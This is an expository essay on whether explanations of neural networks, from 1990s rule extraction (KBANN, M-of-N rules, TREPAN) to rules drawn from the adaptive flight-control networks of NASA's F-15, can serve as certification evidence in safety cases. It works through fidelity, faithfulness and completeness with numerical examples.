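# Can mechanistic explanations of a model count as certification evidence?

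## What certification asks of an explanation

Certification is the formal acceptance, by someone other than the developer, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, as do their engines and flight-control software. Nuclear plants, railway signals and weapons go through comparable procedures. The developer gathers the evidence because it built the system and kept its records. An independent person or body, called the assessor, then judges whether the evidence supports a safety claim. Certification evidence is the material an assessor may rely on when accepting a stated claim.

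Since the 1990s, researchers have hoped to add to certification evidence an explanation of what happens inside a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following instructions a programmer wrote. Judging whether that hope is reasonable requires knowing what assessors already rely on, and why.

### The assessor and the safety case

In American civil aviation the assessor is a government regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the ministry can appoint an Independent Safety Auditor for a British defence project, and the contractor must then give that auditor reasonable access to the design's safety records. In both cases the assessor did not build the system and will rarely have the time or staff to repeat the developer's work, so the evidence has to be something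 an outsider can check.

British practice is to organise the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted them, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

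A safety case is a tree of claims and evidence. The top claim is broad, for instance that a car can safely drive itself on motorways. It branches into narrower claims about particular hazards, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report, a calculation or a service record. The ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), sets out the minimum a safety case must contain. The developer must show that the system meets every safety requirement, or that something adequately makes up for any failure to meet one. The developer must also show that the requirements are valid for the system as built, that each derived requirement traces back to its source, and that competent people did the work.

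Evidence supports a safety case only when an argument connects it to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one proposed safety case for a frontier model because it links its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument in between. Findings about a network's internals are open to the same criticism. For example, finding a component that detects questions about weapons does not support a safety claim until someone explains how the finding bears on safety.

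The Ministry of Defence also expects engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. An explanation method that could only produce reassuring answers would not meet that expectation.

### Evidence from testing and evidence from analysis

Writers on neural network safety distinguish arguments that rest on testing from arguments that rest on analysis. They took this distinction from the British Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), usually cited as Defence Standard 00-55. The ministry declared the standard obsolete in April 2005, but it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) explains the decision to bring it back.

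Engineers gather test evidence by running the system on a set of inputs, comparing its outputs with the right ones and counting the failures. According to *Software Reliability Techniques*, a chapter of a British manual on defence reliability, most software has so many combinations of inputs and internal states that engineers have tried only a small proportion of them when the system enters service. Drawing the tests from conditions that resemble service improves the evidence, but it still supports only modest claims. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a companion chapter, states that software that has run for a time *t* without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* without failing.

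An analytical argument tries to show that a fault is logically impossible. Suppose the hazard is a control signal that arrives too late. Instead of timing many runs, as a tester would, an analyst would find the slowest path through the code that any input could trigger and show that it finishes before the deadline. *Software Reliability Techniques* notes that analysis can be easier than testing for very rare failures, on the order of one in a billion hours. Some doubt always remains, because the analyst has made assumptions about the environment and the method of proof may be unsound.

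*Software Reliability Evaluation* classifies exhaustive testing as analysis, even though it involves running the program. Exhaustive testing is feasible only for small and simple systems. The difference is therefore that analysis reaches a conclusion about every case within its assumptions, while testing reaches one about a sample. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* holds that a safety case for high-criticality uses needs both analysis and testing.

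### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Evidence can also concern either the system or how it was developed. Process evidence shows that the developer held the prescribed reviews, used suitable tools and employed qualified staff. Product evidence describes the system itself, such as its measured failure rate or its longest possible response time. The guidance volume of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/2(1997)* (1997), has a separate annex for each.

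Many software standards rely on process. They assign software an assurance level, which is the rigour required given how severe a failure would be, and prescribe techniques for each level. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly (2002), in *Software Safety Arguments*, object that it is hard to check whether software developed this way is as safe as its level implies. They want the argument to rest on evidence about the product. Feakins and colleagues put more weight on process. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made sound decisions throughout development, and that an absence of crashes in tests would be a poor substitute for those decisions. I think the two positions would be compatible if not for neural networks, whose development includes a training run with a result nobody designed in detail.

 

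Weaver and colleagues also distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is soundly based. If an explanation of a network shows that a hazardous output cannot occur, it is direct evidence that is analytical and about the product. Measurements of the explanation's quality are its backing evidence, and without them the assessor has no reason to believe the explanation.

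### Why neural networks fit badly

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, which engineers arrange in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training gradually adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs on the training examples are close to the desired ones. A small controller may have a few hundred weights, and a large language model has billions.

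Language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list, which later layers read. The model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

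Such systems complicate a safety case in two ways, the first of which concerns the specification. Engineers use machine learning largely because they cannot write down the function they want. For example, no document defines, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. Training examples serve as the specification instead, and they cover a limited number of cases. A reviewer therefore cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. The Ministry of Defence concedes that such tracing may be impossible in systems that contain machine learning, and asks the contractor for alternative arguments.

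The weights cause the other difficulty. A reviewer can usually state the purpose of a line of source code but not of a single weight, even though every weight is a number in a file and the arithmetic is simple. Kurd and Kelly describe typical networks as scattering their function across the weights in an incomprehensible fashion. That leaves the assessor with test results and little analysis. Writing in the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly saw this as the reason networks in safety-critical settings stayed in advisory roles, and they drew up safety criteria in response.

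The more recent *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary for learned components in aircraft, from data quality to robustness against unexpected inputs. It still leaves open how much of that evidence would suffice at a given level of criticality.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and completeness

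An explanation might supply the missing analysis if it is good enough. "Good" here covers at least three properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which explanation and network give the same output. Write N for the network, E for the explanation and D for the distribution:

fidelity = P(E(x) = N(x)), with x drawn from D

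Researchers estimate fidelity by running the explanation and the network on a sample of inputs and dividing the number of agreements by the sample size. If the outputs are continuous, such as a rudder angle, they have to state how close two outputs must be to count as agreeing. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the network's outputs with the right answers. An explanation with perfect fidelity also reproduces the network's mistakes.

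An explanation is faithful to the extent that the internal causes it names produce the output, and complete to the extent that it includes everything that can change the output on the declared inputs.

Suppose a network brakes a car using camera images. During training, it learned to respond to an obstacle's shadow on the road and ignore the obstacle itself. The developer tests it on 10,000 scenes from a sunny track, where every obstacle has a shadow and nothing else casts one. The developer then proposes "brake if obstacle" as the explanation of the network's behavior.

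| Scene | Network | Rule "brake if obstacle" | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and shadow | Brakes | Brake | Yes |
| Neither | Drives on | Drive on | Yes |
| Obstacle, no shadow (overcast sky) | Drives on | Brake | No |
| Shadow, no obstacle (under a bridge) | Brakes | Drive on | No |

The rule has 100% fidelity on the tests but is wrong about the cause. Testing a million more scenes from the same track would not change the figure. On a road where 5% of scenes have a shadow without an obstacle or an obstacle without a shadow, fidelity drops to 95%, and that 5% includes every scene where the car fails to brake for an obstacle.

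The network also passes all 10,000 tests, but the test report and the explanation don't confirm each other, because both depend on the same coincidence in the same scenes. Weaver and colleagues list independence among the qualities that make a body of evidence sufficient, and these two pieces of evidence are not independent.

Looking inside the network helps, but it doesn't automatically reveal what the network detects. An engineer could find a neuron that drives the braking, hold its activity at zero and see the braking stop. This is an ablation, which means removing a component or overwriting its activity to see what depends on it. It shows that the braking depends on the neuron, but not whether the neuron detects obstacles or shadows, because the two coincide in the track's scenes. To find out, the engineer has to separate them, for example by erasing the shadow from a picture of an obstacle,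 or trace the weights back from the neuron to the patch of road that excites it.

Suppose the engineer does so and corrects the rule to "brake if shadow". The explanation is now faithful, but it is evidence against the developer's claim that the car stops for obstacles. It may also still be incomplete. If the network contains a pathway that suppresses braking when low sun dazzles the camera, the corrected rule omits something that can change the output. Whether this omission makes the explanation incomplete depends on the declared inputs. Aviation researchers, including Agogino and colleagues, use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions for which engineers design a system. The explanation is complete only if the developer excludes low sun from that domain and can enforce the exclusion.

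All three words vary in meaning from author to author. Many writers on machine learning treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms. Others measure "faithfulness" by checking how well a few chosen components reproduce the model's behaviour after the rest are ablated, which is largely a comparison of outputs. Safety engineers tend to apply "complete" to a set of requirements. Completeness as defined above is closer to what Weaver and colleagues call coverage, the proportion of a safety goal that the evidence addresses. To interpret a score under any of these names, a reader needs to know what the researchers compared and on which inputs.

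### Mechanistic interpretability and the open question

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights and activity, which parts carry out which steps of a computation. They look for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that carry out one behaviour, and test their account by ablation and similar interventions. The older approach often produced a surrogate, a simpler model such as a rule set or decision tree that people read in place of the network. A surrogate such as "brake if obstacle" can match the network's outputs while working in an entirely different way. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about the network's actual parts, so an experiment on those parts can prove it wrong. This testability is its main attraction for certification, but a claim about parts also needs more than a high fidelity score to show that it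 is correct.

Seven attempts to use mechanistic explanations for assurance, the earliest from the 1990s, can help an assessor decide how to treat such explanations. They cover systems ranging from flight controllers with a modest number of inputs to frontier language models. For each attempt, the question is whether the explanation was accurate, complete and causally correct enough to support the intended safety claim.

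## Rules extracted from knowledge-based networks

The earliest of the seven attempts began in molecular biology. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, had textbook rules for recognising certain stretches of DNA, but the rules were too strict to be of much use. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), turned the rules into a neural network, trained it on examples and translated the result back into rules. A network built this way is called a hybrid network. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) concentrate on the last step, which they consider possibly the hardest.

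A KBANN network is a favourable case for explanation. Its designers know what nearly every unit stood for before training, and the DNA network had only about 3,000 connections. If an assessor cannot rely on rules extracted from such a network, rules from less orderly networks are unlikely to be more reliable.

### Turning rules into a network

Take the rule "A if B and C and D and not E". KBANN creates one unit for the conclusion A and connects it to B, C, D and E. Each condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and each condition that must be false gets −ω. The unit's threshold, which Towell and Shavlik call its bias and subtract from the weighted sum, is

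threshold = (P − ½)ω

where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) sets ω to 4 because that value worked well in practice. The threshold for A is then 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted sum is 12, and the unit's activation (its output, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.88. If any one condition fails, the sum drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12.

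Alternative rules, such as "A if B, or A if C", need a threshold of only ω/2, so that one true condition is enough. When two alternative rules each have several conditions, KBANN first gives each rule its own unit. Otherwise, true conditions from both rules could together exceed the threshold even when neither rule holds.

At this point the network classifies every input exactly as the rules do, so the rules are a perfect explanation by construction. The next steps allow training to depart from the rules. KBANN adds inputs that an expert thinks are relevant but the rules omit, and adds hidden units (units between input and output) if the user asks for them. It links every unit to all the units one level below, giving a weight of zero to links the rules don't specify. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight and bias, because training cannot separate units that are exactly alike.

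KBANN networks are trained with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting each weight according to its contribution to the error. They start with confident answers, and training with the usual error measure hardly corrects a confident answer even when it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik therefore switched to cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Nothing in this procedure forces a unit to keep its meaning. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that meanings were usually quite stable, but they warn that meanings can shift a lot when the starting rules lack a term the task requires, because training then adapts an existing unit to make up for the missing term. They also tried penalising changes to the original weights, which made trained networks easier to interpret, but they left the penalty out of the 1994 experiments. Their extraction method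 copies each unit's old name into the new rules, so an assessor who reads "minus-10 site" in an extracted rule is trusting a label that the unit had before training.

### Extracting M-of-N rules

The obvious way to read a unit is to look for every set of inputs that is sufficient to switch it on and write each set down as a rule. Towell and Shavlik call this approach SUBSET. The number of sets to check can double with each added input, so every practical version cuts the search short. The rules it does find are often repetitive. Four separate rules may amount to "any 3 of these 4 conditions", and that observation gave Towell and Shavlik the idea of searching for rules of the form "M of these N conditions" from the start. Their method has six steps:

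1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging the two closest groups until no two groups lie within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Eliminate the groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on.
4. Refit the biases by further backpropagation while holding the weights fixed, because the first three steps may have changed when units switch on.
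5. Write one rule for each unit from the remaining weights and the bias.
6. Simplify the rule by removing the numbers where possible.

As an example of the last step, suppose each true condition among B, C, D and E adds 5.1 to a total, each true condition among X, Y and Z adds 3.5, and A holds when the total exceeds 10. The method replaces this formula with three rules. A holds if any two of B, C, D and E are true, if one of them and two of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. The method keeps the original formula when simplifying it would take more than five rules.

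Elimination, the third step, works in two ways. An exact check compares the most a group can contribute with the totals that the other groups can reach, and removes the group if it could never push the unit across its threshold. A heuristic then runs each training example through the network, setting one group's input to zero at a time, and removes any group whose absence never changes the unit's state. The heuristic is an ablation, and its result holds only for the training examples that Towell and Shavlik used.

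They acknowledge that unless the rules copy the network exactly, the two will sometimes produce different outputs, generally because many low-weight links missing from the rules add up.

### Results on two DNA tasks

Promoters are short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Each example in the promoter task is a sequence of 57 nucleotides (A, G, T or C), and the data contain 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The 14 starting rules required exact matches at two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their positions, and further matches meant to capture the twist of the DNA. No sequence met all these requirements, so the rules rejected all 106 examples and their accuracy was 50%.

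The network's second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out. There are two kinds of boundary, and about half the examples contain neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available sequences, and their 21 starting rules classified 61% correctly.

The accuracy figures come from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, in which the data are split into ten parts and each part is used once to test a model trained on the other nine. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the SUBSET rules and than rules from three methods that use no neural network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the network itself. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were slightly more accurate than the network, though the difference was within statistical error, and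 the SUBSET rules were far less accurate than either.

The M-of-N method also produced far fewer rules than SUBSET. It extracted nine from a promoter network trained on all the examples, while SUBSET, even with its search cut short, produced 322 for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. One of the nine rules recognises the minus-35 site when any three of five listed nucleotides are in place, whereas the starting rules required all five. The starting rules about the twist of the DNA had disappeared. A method that edits rules directly dropped them too, so the biology behind them may have been weak.

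Fidelity is the more relevant figure for an assessor. Towell and Shavlik measured it on the training examples, and also separately for the examples that the network classified correctly and incorrectly:

| Agreement with the network | Promoters, M-of-N | Promoters, SUBSET | Splice junctions, M-of-N | Splice junctions, SUBSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 99% | 87% | 93% | 86% |
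| Where the network is right | 98% | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| Where the network is wrong | 10% | 24% | 31% | 38% |

(One of the M-of-N figures for promoters must be slightly off, since 98% and 10% cannot average to 99%.)

The bottom row counts against using the rules as certification evidence. A promoter example has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagree with a mistaken network, the rules are right. This happened in about nine of every ten cases where the network was wrong. These percentages rest on small numbers because the network made few mistakes on its training examples, but the splice-junction results show the same pattern. An assessor who used the rules to find where the network fails would miss most of its failures, and would miss even more if the rules described the biology more accurately.

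Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and resolves it by separating two purposes. Someone using a network to find good rules should judge them only by accuracy, while someone trying to understand the network should judge them only by fidelity. In a certification project, the choice depends on what the developer installs. If the rules themselves run in the aircraft, the network was only a design aid, and engineers can review nine rules as they would any other small program. If the network runs in the aircraft, engineers should judge the rules by their fidelity to it, not by their accuracy.

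### Three inputs out of 128

Even a very high fidelity score can hide an error that matters. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier account of the method, illustrates extraction on a unit with seven inputs. After averaging, three weights are 6.1, four are 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. One input with a large weight and all four with small weights total 10.5, which is below the threshold, so the small-weight inputs never affect the result and the rule "2 of the 3 large-weight inputs" is exact.

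In a slightly different version of the example, the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 10. The large weights are 6 each, and the small weights are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 4.3. Each of the seven inputs is either on or off, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations.

| Large inputs on | Possible inputs | Weighted sum | Unit | Rule "2 of the 3 large inputs" |
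|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 to 4.3 | Off | Off |
| 1 | 48 | 6 to 10.3 | On for 3, off for 45 | Off |
| 2 | 48 | 12 to 16.3 | On | On |
| 3 | 16 | 18 to 22.3 | On | On |

The rule fails when exactly one large input and all four small inputs are on, because 6 + 4.3 = 10.3. This happens in three of the 128 input combinations, one for each large input. If all combinations are equally likely, the rule's fidelity is 125/128, or 97.7%.

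The exact elimination check would keep the small weights because they can change the result. The heuristic would keep them only if at least one of the three inputs occurred in the training data. With 50 training examples drawn at random from the 128, the chance that none of the three occurs is (125/128)⁵⁰, or about 31%. The method would then delete the small weights. Refitting the bias could not correct the error, because no threshold on the large inputs alone separates the three cases from the other 45 in their row.

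Inputs in real data are seldom equally likely. Suppose each small input is on a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, and each large one is on half the time. The three input combinations that the rule gets wrong then account for about 4 cases in 100,000. A training set of 1,000 examples would have a 96% chance of containing none of them, and the rule's fidelity would rise to 99.996% even though it still gets the same three combinations wrong. If the unit opened a valve, an assessor who trusted the rule would conclude that one large input can never open it. The complete account needs one more rule: "or 1 large input and all 4 small ones".

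Low-weight links caused errors of this sort in Towell and Shavlik's own experiments. They tested KBANN on artificial problems with only 432 possible cases, few enough to check them all. In some runs the network classified every training example correctly but failed on unseen cases because of accidental correlations among low-weight links. Towell and Shavlik report that extraction removed those links and recovered the correct rule. Extraction therefore succeeded as a way of learning the rule, but the extracted rule left out a defect in the network that an assessor would need to know about.

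### TREPAN and the network as an oracle

Shavlik and Mark Craven took a different approach in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, ignores the weights and treats the network as an oracle that can classify any input. It uses the network's outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification.

TREPAN always extends the tree at the point where it stands to gain the most fidelity. For each endpoint n it calculates

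f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is the agreement between tree and network on those inputs. It then splits the endpoint with the highest value, usually on an M-of-N test. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN invents more, choosing random values that satisfy the tests higher up, and has the network classify them. In the published experiments it considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split and stopped at 15 splits.

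| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on examples held back from training, a harder test than the training examples used for the M-of-N rules, and their promoter dataset was larger and more complex. They describe the trees as close approximations of the networks. That seems generous for promoters, where the tree and the network disagree on one example in seven, even though the tree's accuracy is only three points lower. Because the task has two possible answers, the figures also imply that the tree was right on about 60% of the examples the network got wrong.

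Queries address one weakness of the elimination heuristic, since TREPAN can query the network on combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. In the 128-input example, with all inputs equally likely, about 23 of 1,000 queries would hit the troublesome cases. The tree may still not represent them, because TREPAN stops extending a branch once there is enough evidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. If the first split is "2 of the 3 large inputs", 64 of the 128 inputs fail the test, and the network gives "off" for 61 of them, or 95.3%. With enough queries, TREPAN would stop there and leave the same three errors in place.

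The queries also come from an artificial distribution. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how often it occurs in the training data, subject to the tree's constraints. It may therefore query combinations that never occur in service and rarely try a dangerous combination of features that usually occur together.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method closer to what safety engineers call analysis. It assigns each unit a range of possible activations and narrows the ranges using the network's equations. If no activations fit the assumed ranges, the assumed situation cannot occur. For the seven-input unit, this kind of reasoning proves half of the rule. With two large inputs on, the sum is at least 12, so the unit must be on. The other half fails, because with one large input on the sum can reach 10.3.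 Craven and Shavlik note that Thrun's method can verify an M-of-N rule against a network but has no way to find concise rules to verify. Hardness results, which are part of why rule extraction stalled, limit such checks further.

Perfect fidelity is possible for some networks, but it requires many more rules. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts an entire network into a list of rules that always gives the same answer as the network. It also provides a shorter, more readable list with fidelity below 100%. The first few rules account for most of the fidelity. The many remaining rules cover unusual inputs and may be the ones worth reading in a safety case.

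### The 1995 taxonomy and its criteria

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed one that later surveys have largely kept. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) summarises its five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether it works on other kinds of network, the quality of the rules and how much computation the method needs.

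A decompositional method extracts rules for each unit and combines them, while a pedagogical method extracts rules using only the network's inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules that lead directly from input to output. M-of-N extraction is decompositional, and Towell and Shavlik restrict it to networks built from rules. TREPAN is pedagogical and would work on almost any classifier.

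Andrews and colleagues judge rules by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting the rules and their conditions.

These criteria are better suited to a researcher comparing extraction methods than to an assessor who must accept or reject one particular network. Consistency across training sessions is evidence about the process, which is useful if the developer plans to retrain. Comprehensibility makes a review feasible but does not show whether the rules are true of the network. No criterion covers faithfulness, so rules that reflect a coincidence can score perfectly on all four.

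El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list completeness, but define it as the share of examples to which some rule applies. By that measure, "on if 2 of the 3 large inputs, otherwise off" is 100% complete, since it gives an answer for all 128 inputs, including the three it gets wrong. In *Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark (1998) came closer to an assessor's concern, noting that a common fault of existing methods was that the explanation was not equivalent to the network.

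### What the authors claimed about safety

Towell and Shavlik argue in their 1993 paper that people can hardly trust a network in practical use if they cannot follow its decisions. They present their rules mainly as a way to correct biological theories and pass on what a network has learned, not as certification evidence. Craven and Shavlik likewise hold that designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in its performance. Neither paper discusses safety-critical systems.

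In their survey, Andrews and colleagues warned that networks might not realise their full potential without some way to explain them. Another survey, *The truth is in there* (Tickle, Golea and colleagues, 1997), described the lack of explanations as a recognised obstacle to wider use. An explanation that would not satisfy an assessor can still remove that obstacle by making people more willing to use a network. Researchers at the University of York later built a safety lifecycle around hybrid networks.

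## Rules extracted from the neural flight controller of NASA's F-15

Rule extraction reached aviation in the early 2000s, through a project to keep damaged aircraft controllable. NASA, Boeing and two research groups in West Virginia had fitted an F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) investigated whether extracted rules could help verify the network. They worked at the Institute for Scientific Research, one of the project's partners, so they were producing evidence for an assessor rather than assessing the network themselves.

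They considered ordinary testing adequate for non-critical networks but not for certifying a safety-critical one. A network that changes after delivery is harder still to certify, because the tests were run on an earlier version.

### The aircraft and its networks

The F-15 had canards (small movable wings ahead of the main ones), engine nozzles that could redirect thrust, and electronic flight controls. Engineers could use this equipment to simulate a failed control surface in flight.

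A flight controller must predict how the aircraft will respond to a disturbance or a command. Engineers describe the response with numbers called stability and control derivatives. One gives the change in pitching moment (the turning force that raises or lowers the nose) for a small change in the angle at which the wing meets the air. In the F-15, a network with fixed weights supplied baseline values for the derivatives. A second kind of network, the dynamic cell structure (DCS), learned how the derivatives changed in flight, for instance after an actuator failed.

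This first version of the system flew in the summer of 2003 in an open-loop configuration. The DCS networks learned from flight data, but the flight controller did not yet use what they had learned.

### A network made of regions

Each neuron in a DCS network is a point in the space of possible inputs, and its weights are the coordinates of that point. For any input, the network looks up the nearest neuron instead of passing weighted sums through layers. Each neuron therefore has a region containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other neuron. The regions fit together without gaps, in a pattern called a Voronoi diagram.

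Training moves the points. When an input v arrives, the nearest neuron, at position w, moves a fraction ε of the way towards it:

change in w = ε(v − w)

Neighbouring neurons also move towards the input, by a separate fraction of their distance from it. To keep track of which neurons are neighbours, the training procedure sets the link between the nearest and second-nearest neurons to full strength, weakens other links, and drops any that fall below a threshold. It can also add neurons. Darrah and colleagues warn that a network this free to change its structure could settle on a poor or even wrong solution.

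The F-15 system had five DCS networks, one for each of five force and moment coefficients. The network for pitching moment took four inputs (Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip angle) and produced four derivatives.

### One box per region

Darrah and colleagues adapted their extraction algorithm from one for a related type of network. It writes one rule for each neuron:

1. Train the network and record which neuron was nearest to each training example.
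2. Collect the examples that share a nearest neuron into a cell.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input within the cell.
4. Join these intervals with "and" to form the condition of the rule.
5. Give the neuron's category as the conclusion or, if the outputs are continuous, an interval for each output.

The condition describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. Its limits are the smallest and largest training values in the cell, and the neuron's position affects them only by determining which examples the cell contains.

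Boxes fit these regions badly because the boundaries between regions usually slant. If two neurons have centres at (0,0) and (2,2), the boundary runs halfway between them, along the line x + y = 2. Training points at (1.8,0) and (0,1.8) both belong to the first region. The smallest box around them runs from 0 to 1.8 on each axis, so it also contains (1.5,1.5). That point is 2.12 from the first centre and 0.71 from the second, so it belongs to the second region. About 40% of the box lies in that region. The box also leaves out parts of the first region, such as the point (1.9,0).

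*Rule Extraction and Insertion* (Elsarrar, 2019), a thesis that Darrah supervised, acknowledges that the boxes can overlap and extend into other regions, but adds that overlap becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. More inputs also make a box more likely to miss examples from its own region, however. Suppose a cell contains 30 training examples. A new example from the same region has a 29/31, or 94%, chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values of one input. To be inside the box, it must do so for every input, and the chance of that is 77% with four independent inputs and 63% with seven. No rule applies to an example outside every box, although the network still produces an output.

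### Agreement between rules and network

Darrah and colleagues first tested the method on the Iris data, a standard dataset with four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. They divided the flowers into five groups of 30, trained the network on four groups, extracted rules from it, and compared the rules' classifications with the network's on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test. The rules and the network agreed on 123 of the 150 flowers (82%). This is lower than any of the fidelity figures for TREPAN's decision trees, even though Iris is usually considered an easy dataset. Darrah and colleagues do not distinguish flowers that the rules assigned to a different species than the network did from flowers that matched no rule.

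Elsarrar's later tests, on death rates in 3,058 American counties, show how much that distinction can matter. In one test with eight variables, the rules and the network could both classify only 7.2% of the counties, and they agreed on 94.6% of those. If a missing answer counts as a disagreement, fidelity is about 7%. In another test, the overlap was only 0.7% of the data. Every input has a nearest neuron, so the missing answers were presumably due to gaps in the rules.

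Darrah and colleagues trained the flight networks on data from an F-15 simulator, but they give no agreement figure for these networks. They explain that accuracy is harder to determine here than in the flower example because the network outputs a number while the rule gives an interval, and a wide enough interval would contain almost any number. They planned to examine how much of the input space the rules covered and how far the boxes' edges lay from the true boundaries, but had not settled on a measure.

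They do print three rules from the pitching-moment network:

| Quantity | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip angle | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
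| Output: pitching moment due to angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |

Cell 1 ends at Mach 0.7738 and cell 2 starts at 0.77404, so an aircraft at Mach 0.7739 matches neither. There are also much larger gaps, because an input has to satisfy all four of a cell's conditions at once. At Mach 0.75, an altitude of 20,000 and an angle of attack of 2, the speed fits only cell 1, while the altitude and angle fit only cell 2. Leaving sideslip aside, the three cells fill about 14% of the combined range of speed, altitude and angle of attack they span. Altitude and angle of attack fall from cell to cell as speed rises, much as they would if the simulated aircraft had accelerated in a descent.

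The paper prints only these three rules, so others may cover the gaps. An assessor would need the full set and a calculation of what it leaves uncovered.

### Checks against the project's documents

Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with two project documents, the software requirements specification and the interface control document. The simplest check compares the input ranges in the requirements with the intervals in the rules. If an interval extends beyond the permitted range, that region needs more simulation. Mach number and altitude should never reach zero in flight, so a rule whose interval includes zero should also be examined more closely. The paper describes faults that such checks might reveal but reports none in the F-15 networks.

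One of its examples is bad initialisation. If the first two neurons start at zero, the regions that develop from them may admit values outside the flight envelope, the conditions in which the aircraft is allowed to fly. Darrah and colleagues say the rule conditions would reveal this, but that seems doubtful with the algorithm they print. Suppose one neuron remains at Mach 0, another sits at Mach 0.75, and all the training data lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The first neuron's region includes everything below Mach 0.375, so the network would use it for an erroneous reading of 0.3. But no training example belongs to that neuron, so it gets no box and every rule stays within the envelope. Because a box cannot extend beyond the data that produced it, the check detects only out-of-range inputs that reached the network during training. That is useful for a system that learns while parts of the aircraft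 are failing, but the neurons' positions need a separate check.

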